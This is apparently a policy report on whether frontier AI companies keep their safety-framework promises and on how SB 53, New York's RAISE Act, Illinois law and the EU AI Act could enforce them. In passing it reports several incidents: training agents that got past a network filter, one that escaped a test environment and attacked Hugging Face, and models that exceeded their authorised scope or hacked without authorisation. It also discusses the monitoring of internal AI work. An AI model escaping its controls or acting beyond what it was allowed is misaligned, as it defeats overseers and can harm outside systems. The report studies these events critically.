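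The Trump administration has been openly hostile to a slowdown. Trump rejected the idea because he thought the United States would lose ground, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Vice President JD Vance suspected that companies "begging the government to regulate them" might be serving themselves, and said their requests came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

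Amodei's own figures show why the race with China is a real concern. He says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a 90-day wait is between a quarter and half of that lead. But the wait he proposes would delay progress by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with older models while they studied the new one. He also wants to keep restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which could preserve some of the lead. The share of the lead lost to a waiting period depends on how much the newest model speeds up research, and companies have published little about that.

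*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, supports Vance's suspicion in more detail. It argues that the rules would benefit Anthropic and other large companies, while heavy compliance costs would "strangle new companies in the cradle". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, likewise thinks that regulating developers with large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out. He adds that Amodei would give officials a kill switch over AI without explaining who would oversee them.

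The objection about start-ups is only partly convincing. Rules for frontier developers would not apply to most small companies, and a start-up aiming for the frontier would already need enormous sums for computing power. The objection is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mowshowitz, who supports regulation, thinks such models presumably couldn't meet the standard Anthropic recommends industry-wide for known biological weapons, because their developers can't monitor how people use them. A law based on that standard could shut out some of Anthropic's competitors, even unintentionally.

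Supporters of regulation can reply that a company's self-interest doesn't make its proposal wrong. A rule that helps Anthropic may also prevent an attack, and lawmakers could write it without giving Anthropic the final decision. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to dismiss, because a regulator with the power to block models could use it to favour or punish particular companies. Courts could review the regulator's decisions and it could publish its reasons, which could limit that risk, but the decisions would still have to be quick enough to keep up with AI development.

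### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of this disagreement is about how much delay is worth accepting for how much safety, which evidence can't settle. Four other questions are factual:

- Do companies keep their commitments when doing so costs them revenue or a lead? If they usually do, even a framework they can rewrite deserves some trust. If they change the text whenever it becomes expensive, the public has only the judgement of their leaders to rely on.
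- Can the law reach the commitments that matter? A law that only made companies follow their own frameworks would give them a reason to promise less. Amodei's plan needs a regulator that can judge whether safeguards are good enough, and act before a model is in use.
- Can outsiders check what companies say? Audits, perplexity thresholds and pressure from recruits all depend on it, and so would any agreement between rivals.
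- Do the controls work? A company could keep every promise, under a regulator that enforced every rule, and still have filters that miss dangerous requests or monitoring that fails to stop an attack.

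## Whether companies keep their commitments when keeping them is costly

The clearest broken promises on the public record concern paperwork, such as safety reports that came out late. Promises that require a company to sacrifice more are harder to judge. Companies have changed some of them before having to meet them, and have worded others so loosely that outsiders can't tell whether the companies kept them.

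The table sorts the main cases by outcome. "Changed before it applied" means the company withdrew or loosened a commitment before any model triggered it.

| Date | Company | Commitment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Test its models on schedule | Missed: it admitted that some tests were three days late |
| March 2025 | Google | Publish a safety report for each significant new model | Missed by about three weeks, though Google disputes this |
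| April 2025 | OpenAI | Hold back models with High persuasion ability | Changed before it applied |
| May 2025 | xAI | Finish its safety framework within three months | Missed by more than three months |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model that may need them | Kept at a cost |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Changed before it applied |
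| July 2025 | xAI | Publish test results for its models | Missed: Grok 4's came out over a month late |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if its safeguards fall short | Changed before it applied |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Halt work on a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards | Impossible to tell |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Put safeguards in place before releasing a Critical model | Kept at a cost, by OpenAI's own judgement |
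| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release GPT-6.1 Astra only with adequate safeguards | It held the model back at a cost; impossible to tell whether the framework required this |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Carry out its plans for automated research | Impossible to tell: partly done |

### Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

The best example of a company keeping a burdensome promise is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company as calling this a "precautionary and provisional action", taken because it couldn't clearly rule out the risk. Jared Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons.

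Anthropic's policy at the time required this caution. The company could release the model only with ASL-3 safeguards, and only after running a further assessment to confirm that the model needed nothing stronger.

Anthropic had an easier option. The LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve a report arguing that a model was below the threshold. The test results were ambiguous enough that the company could have written such a report. Instead, it accepted filters that sometimes blocked harmless requests from paying customers.

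Anthropic had also loosened an older promise by the time Opus 4 came out. In 2023 it promised to define its ASL-4 tests before it trained a model that needed ASL-3, but its later policy let it wait until a model approached the next threshold. Obsolete based its charge of backpedalling on this change. The protections against biological misuse were still real and costly, so both descriptions of the release are fair.

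### Promises changed before they applied

OpenAI's 2023 framework barred it from releasing a model that still rated High for persuasion after safeguards. OpenAI had rated models such as GPT-4o and o1 Medium, one level below High. The limit had never stopped a release when OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. OpenAI may have believed its stated reason, but outsiders don't know how close its next models were to High, so they can't tell what OpenAI avoided by making the change.

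The competitor clause that OpenAI added at the same time is a similar case. OpenAI isn't known to have used it, but a careless release by a rival can now excuse OpenAI from a requirement that used to apply regardless of what rivals did.

In February 2026, Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause. In all these cases the company dropped a commitment that would have become expensive if a model had triggered it. The small number of openly broken promises is therefore less reassuring than it looks, since a company that expects a promise to become expensive can usually change it first. The timing of each change also matters. A company that loosens a limit years before any model comes near it has probably changed its mind about the risk, whereas one that does so a few months before has a stronger motive to save money.

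### Late reports at Google and xAI

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports, including safety test results, for significant new public models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published the model's safety report on 16 April. Google said the first release was experimental and the report would come with general availability, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). This explanation is weak because the public could already use the model. In August 2025, TIME reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of also breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

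xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed on 10 May without one, as TechCrunch noted in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025), and the finished framework came out on 20 August. In between, xAI released Grok 4 without the test results it had committed to share, and published them on the same day as the framework.

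Writing a report is cheap for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Google could have finished its report before the launch or delayed the launch by a few weeks. These lapses therefore show how little priority the companies gave the promises, but they are weaker evidence of what the companies would do if keeping a promise meant giving up a product.

Anthropic's late tests were less serious. In its first year under the policy, the company completed some evaluations three days late and found that its instructions for other evaluations were unclear, according to the news site AI Productivity. The delay is unlikely to have endangered anyone, and Anthropic reported it even though no outsider was in a position to notice.

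### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

The commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework became harder to keep in August 2026, when the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity. That made its promises about Critical models relevant, including the one to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

On 7 August OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Whether its commitments required a full halt depends on whether "cannot rule out Critical" counts as Critical, and OpenAI has not taken a position on that.

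OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns investors AI could threaten humanity in its IPO prospectus* reports that OpenAI used the time to strengthen monitoring, alignment and security. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

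On 1 September, four days after that run began, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. Restarting was consistent with the framework if OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards by 28 August. If it hadn't, and the run was further development of Astra, restarting would have broken the promise to halt once the model counted as Critical. The April 2025 text doesn't specify these safeguards, but OpenAI could have done so internally and never promised to publish the specification, so outsiders can't tell whether it broke the promise.

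OpenAI's conduct at release is easier to match to the framework. It began rolling Astra out on 3 September, first to selected organisations and then more widely. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities. The framework calls for safeguards of this kind, though OpenAI alone decided that these were sufficient. OpenAI presumably lost revenue by adopting them, because customers would have paid for the abilities it withheld.

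The next pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

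The framework requires safeguards during a Critical model's development, and an agent that gets past a filter is evidence that at least one of them has failed. A cautious reader could therefore have concluded that OpenAI had to stop work on Astra until it fixed the problem. The framework does not specifically require a company-wide pause after an escape, however, and OpenAI's pause seems to have gone further than stopping work on Astra, since it covered all of the company's most capable models.

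Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the model had Astra's hacking ability, it could have caused severe harm without any malicious user, by attacking something nobody had asked it to attack. OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the framework forbade the release. It could also have decided that customers wouldn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Because safety and commercial interest both favoured giving up the release, the decision is a poor test of what OpenAI does when they conflict.

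The delay was also fairly short. By mid-November OpenAI had released successor models, which Mowshowitz's *AI #196* calls Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. So the company gave up a few weeks of sales of a new model, when the Hugging Face incident had already put it under pressure from the public and Congress. That is more than most companies have given up for safety, but we can't infer from it how long OpenAI would wait if the problem took a year to fix.

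### The part of its policy that Anthropic activated

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of the story's headline and opening, links the activation to the threshold for dramatically faster AI development. This threshold is the second of the two tests for automated research, and Anthropic had already declared it met in a stock market filing on 10 November.

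Zinner traces how the declaration emerged through successive edits to the prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, and removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

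Some coverage overstated what followed. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* says in a subheading that Anthropic had to introduce new safety measures before it listed its shares. The policy has no such deadline. It commits Anthropic to a set of projects, whose progress by the end of November was uneven:

| Plan at the threshold | Public evidence |
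|---|---|
| Test its own safeguards better than its bug bounty programme does | Done: Anthropic declared this finished on 6 October |
| Log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs | Partly done: the August Risk Report describes automated monitoring of internal use |
| Ambitious security research | Under way since spring; results mostly unpublished |
| Systematic alignment assessments | The August Risk Report draws on one |
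| Risk Reports with outside review | METR reviewed the research section of the August report; the next report is due by February 2027 |

The logging project matters most for this danger. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that as Claude takes over more of its research, the company "may lose visibility" into processes that people could then struggle to understand or control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes monitoring that mostly examines activity afterwards, along with some tools that block actions as they happen. The plan calls for coverage of all critical development work, whether done by staff or by models. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic planned to have the monitoring and the stronger security in place by the time it reached the threshold. If so, both needed to be finished by 10 November, and the public evidence doesn't show that they were.

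A shorter deadline may also apply. If the November determination triggers the policy's 30-day rule for riskier internal models, Anthropic must publish an analysis by 10 December. But Anthropic based the determination on models it expects to build, so it can argue that the 30 days haven't started. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, promised on 5 November to share a report "in the coming weeks" on how far the company was meeting the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Readers could answer most of these questions from a full report.

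Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead also applies if it is about to have a highly capable model. Its own forecast of future models, on which it based the decision, seems to put it in that position. Anthropic would still judge for itself whether any competitor was close.

Anthropic may also have declared the threshold late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' broader study of Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra of METR said the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the models had crossed it by mid-July, Anthropic's plans should have applied about four months earlier than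 they did.

The measurements don't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold of a twofold speedup. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes 2, and Anthropic measures the threshold from a different baseline. Rodriguez reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with a best guess of about 80%, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

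Anthropic announced several costly steps on 30 November. The Straits Times reports that it delayed its next training run, paused general releases, postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The fixes are useful, though they aren't the ambitious research in the plan. These steps are evidence of caution, but they don't show that Anthropic has carried out its policy.

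### Costly choices that no framework required

Amodei relies heavily on such voluntary choices to defend Anthropic's record. He writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, he gave examples including strict biological filters, a delay to Anthropic's Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a dispute with the US defence department.

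Mowshowitz accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these choices cost the company a lot, but he thinks other considerations compelled several of them. Most of the choices also have little to do with Anthropic's framework, with the exception of the biological filters, which it required. Refusing Chinese customers may show that Anthropic will give up money on principle, but it is weak evidence that the company would obey a safety rule it had come to think was mistaken.

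Calvin's own list has a similar limitation, since neither Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals nor its heavy spending on automating research broke a promise. His stronger examples are the February rewrite and a letter to Congress about Claude's unauthorised hacking. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back.

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks last summer after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). No rule required the pause, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly under a flexible policy. But pausing for a few weeks after an embarrassing incident is much easier than keeping to the open-ended pause Anthropic used to promise.

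Any future delay will be harder for Anthropic now that its shares are publicly traded. When trading began on 19 November, Amodei said the company would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). This promise is broader than anything in the company's policy. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had issued a statement the day before accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win trust while it retreated from earlier commitments. Amodei's promise will be easier to assess after a delay has led to a bad quarter for shareholders.

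### What companies' disclosures can establish

The most systematic attempt to score companies on their promises covers an older set of eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These include promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights, let outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated content and publish what their models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into a scoring rubric and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

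OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did especially badly on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen described none of their security and scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54% (16 × 17 ÷ 5), so a few companies described theirs in some detail.

A company that scores zero may have kept its commitment without disclosing it, and a high score doesn't mean a company's defences would stop a thief. The study is a good measure of whether companies can show they kept their word, but not of how they behave under pressure, because most of the eight commitments involve little sacrifice and none requires a company to withhold a model that fails a test.

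The cases in this section have a similar bias. Outsiders can easily see when a safety report is late, so late reports make up most of the known failures. If a company quietly skipped a test or described a borderline result as safe, the public would normally not find out. METR had a rare chance to see such a result when it read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report, and it thought the public version understated the acceleration of AI R&D. Even then, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

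The bias can also hide good behaviour. A company may cancel a dangerous training run and say nothing, to avoid alarming investors or giving rivals ideas. The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because a newspaper reported it, and about Anthropic's three-day delay because Anthropic disclosed it. A company that reports its small lapses will look worse on any such list than one that reports none, which gives every company a reason not to report them.

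## Whether the law can make a framework enforceable

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked little more than bad publicity. Since 1 January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to sue a large developer for not following its framework. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will add a similar duty in 2028. The European Commission can fine developers that fail to manage severe risks from their models.

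The American laws mostly hold a company to whatever it wrote in its framework. Promises with a date or a number can be enforced this way, but it is hard to enforce promises that depend on the company's own view of the risk, including nearly all the promises about when to hold back a model.

### What each law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, counting later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

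The act requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, its response to incidents, and the risks from using its own models internally. The developer decides what those approaches are. It could set every threshold far too high and still meet the requirement to describe its approach to thresholds.

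The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's text closely. The governor signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) followed in July.

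| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
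| Framework | Publish it and comply with it | The same, "in detail" | The same, with a yearly independent audit | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the Code also write a framework |
| Changes to the framework | Publish with reasons within 30 days | The same | The same | Code signatories tell the EU AI Office |
| False statements | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith | The same | The same | Fines for misleading the Commission |
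| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state office for missing filings | Attorney General; a state agency for missing filings | European Commission |
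| Power to withdraw a model | None in the act | None in the act | None in the act | Yes |

Law firms disagree about whether these state laws amount to one system. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they have become a de facto national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first view seems closer to the texts on the central duties, because all three acts define catastrophic risk in the same words and list the same ten subjects for a framework to cover. The acts differ more on deadlines, penalties and audits.

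The American fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The acts cap the fine for each violation but don't define how to count violations, so the total for a long-running breach is uncertain. In Europe, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

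### Companies and risks outside the state laws

SB 53 also imposes duties on frontier developers with less revenue. They must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But its penalties section applies only to large developers, as do the penalties sections in New York's and Illinois's laws. A start-up that spends investors' money on a very large model before it has much revenue could ignore these duties without facing a fine under these sections.

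The definition of catastrophic risk leaves a larger gap. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
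- evade the control of its developer or user.

Hackers who used a model as a tool and directed it closely would not obviously fit any of these, however much damage they did. They might if they gave it a one-line instruction and left it running. So the state laws cover the hypothetical hacking model from earlier in this report for only some attacks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does cover help with large-scale cyberattacks, but OpenAI wrote that document for European law too.

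Incident reporting has a similar problem, as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face illustrates. In a letter to the company on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote that OpenAI's agent had escaped its test environment by exploiting a software flaw, and that OpenAI had failed to confirm that the environment was secure. Most people would call that a serious safety incident, but it is much less clear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report it.

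Under the act, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deception. The remaining category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A court could read that as covering only a disaster with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or as also covering smaller harm from an event that might have become such a disaster.

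Outsiders can't use a records request to find out how OpenAI read the definition, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, which may at least show whether developers report anything.

### Which document a company must follow

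A company that publishes several safety documents has some control over which of its promises become legal duties. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. It uses a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, to set out its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards is in the Preparedness Framework.

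Anthropic makes the same division. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary framework" and covers legal requirements that go beyond it in separate documents. The competitor commitments that might make Anthropic delay a model are therefore in a document it does not present as its legal framework.

A court might not accept this division. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Both voluntary documents fit that definition reasonably well, so the Attorney General could argue that the companies must comply with them too. OpenAI has made this argument slightly easier by stating that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and by referring readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for details of how it approves releases.

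The companies can reasonably reply that they have published a framework, as the act requires, and that if the state could also fine them for breaking stricter voluntary promises, they would have a strong reason to stop making such promises.

The ban on false statements applies more directly to the voluntary documents. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that it logged all critical AI development, knowing that it didn't, it could violate SB 53 even if the Responsible Scaling Policy has no legal force. But honestly announcing a plan and later dropping it is not in itself a false statement, and that is closer to what Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

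Companies can also rewrite the framework that binds them. SB 53 requires them to publish a material change, and their reasons for it, within 30 days of making it. A developer could loosen a threshold on Monday, release a model under the new text on Tuesday and publish that text three weeks later. Readers might notice the change before then, because the developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments with the model.

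### Two clauses from OpenAI's framework

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to record material updates, and its reasons for them, in a changelog "published within 30 days of the update". It also promises not to deploy a model while the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels.

The 30-day deadline for publishing material changes to a framework is easy to breach. If OpenAI changed its definition of the top cyber tier on 1 March and published the change on 15 April, it would be 15 days late. The Attorney General would need both dates, of which only the publication date would be public, and an argument that the change was material. OpenAI would have broken both its own framework and the act, which set the same limit.

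Suppose that OpenAI tests a new model, judges the remaining hacking risk acceptable and releases it. Four months later, the model runs unsupervised for a criminal gang and causes $2 billion in damage. This is the kind of disaster SB 53 is about, yet it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken its promise. The Attorney General would have to prove that the risk was above the acceptable level on the day of release. OpenAI works out that level by reviewing its risk tiers, adding "appropriate safety margins" and making an overall judgement, and the framework doesn't express the level as a probability or an amount of damage. The attack might show that OpenAI judged badly, but not that it released a model whose risk it considered unacceptable.

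The state could still win if, for example, an internal memo showed that the people in charge thought the risk was too high. It could also win if OpenAI had skipped the tests it says models undergo before deployment, or had failed to document its reasons as the framework requires. But these are mostly failures of procedure, and a careful company could avoid all of them and still release the same model.

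The Attorney General might have more success with the ban on false statements. If OpenAI told the public that the risk was acceptable, and that was materially misleading, its defence would require the statement to have been reasonable as well as honest, and OpenAI doesn't set the standard for what is reasonable. But whether a risk is "acceptable" is largely a matter of opinion, and opinions are hard to prove false.

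OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months, and to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. These deadlines, like the one for the changelog, apply to documents, while the clauses on safeguards use words such as "appropriate". SB 53 will therefore probably do more to make developers publish documents on time than to stop a dangerous release.

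The law also gives companies a reason to be vague. SaferAI's graders gave companies points for firm wording, but under SB 53 a company that writes "we will" can be fined for not following through. xAI removed the two numerical limits from its framework six months after the act took effect. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the law influenced the change, but those limits would have been much easier to enforce than its current promise to keep risks acceptable.

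In May, Senator Gounardes introduced a bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), that would require a state office to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", according to the Senate's summary. "Unreasonable" is no more precise than "acceptable", but a regulator would decide what it meant. The bill was still in committee in June.

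### Employees as a source of evidence

Procedural breaches are easier to prove than bad judgement, but someone has to find out about them. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

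These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar rules for the same group of employees, but the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

### The European Union's different approach

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply whether or not the provider has written them into a framework. They also cover more developers than the American laws do, because the Act presumes systemic risk at a tenth of the computing power those laws specify and has no revenue threshold.

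Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to write a framework, and to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the EU's AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

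OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework, which may be the one that matters most in Europe. Officials at the EU AI Office get the full document, which may contain limits and procedures that the summary leaves out. The public can't judge how precise any of these are.

In the example of the hacking model, the Commission would have more options than California. It could ask for OpenAI's documents, have experts evaluate the model and, if it found a serious systemic risk, require OpenAI to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe. It wouldn't have to accept OpenAI's opinion that the risk was acceptable. This comes closest to the independent judgement that Mowshowitz found missing from Amodei's proposals.

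But the Act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk either, and a company could challenge the Commission's judgement in court. The Commission would also need staff able to test the most capable models and willing to order the withdrawal of a product that millions of people use. Many of the most important decisions concern models that a company uses only internally, before any release in Europe, so the Commission may be involved too late.

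### Enforcement so far

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the act when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the act only requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

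The dispute over unclear wording matters to every other developer. Ambiguity protects a company that can rely on whichever reading suits it. But if companies have to resolve doubts before a release, as the Midas Project argued, unclear wording becomes a risk, and their lawyers would push for clearer frameworks. SB 53 doesn't settle which reading a court should prefer.

The complaint can't have been about OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May, three months after the release. A representative of the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", which leaves open whether it would investigate. No fines under the act are known so far. The New York and Illinois laws are untested because neither was in force by early December 2026.

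The European Commission has used its power to request information from developers. Requesting information is a modest step, but a company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer even if the Commission never proves that the company's safeguards were inadequate. California's SB 53 gives state officials no comparable power, though the state's Attorney General has general powers to investigate.

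The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has also opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a law about AI frameworks to challenge a false claim about safety.

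### Misleading consumers and investors

Florida is already using consumer protection law against OpenAI. On 1 June 2026, the state sued five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The filing does not prove these claims.

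The case is about harm to ordinary users, whereas safety frameworks deal with catastrophes, but a similar claim could be based on a framework. If a company advertised a safeguard that it had stopped using, a state could call that deceptive whether or not the framework was legally binding. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of California's maximum, but the total could be much larger if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. Florida has also asked for an injunction, which could change how OpenAI operates.

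Investors have another route, which became more important when Anthropic listed its shares in November. Under American securities law, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue, without needing the Attorney General to act for them, if the registration documents contained a materially false or misleading statement. A warning that something might happen can be misleading if it has already happened. This liability may help to explain why Anthropic repeatedly revised its prospectus as it approached the automated research threshold, and why it declared there that it had met the threshold.

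Securities law can enforce a safety framework only to a limited extent. Courts often treat vague assurances as too general for an investor to rely on, so a statement like "we take safety seriously" is unlikely to support a claim. Damages go to shareholders who lost money, not to people harmed by an attack. Most importantly, the law punishes a company for misdescribing a risk, so a company can take an enormous risk as long as it describes the risk accurately.

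### The White House Accord and federal opposition to state laws

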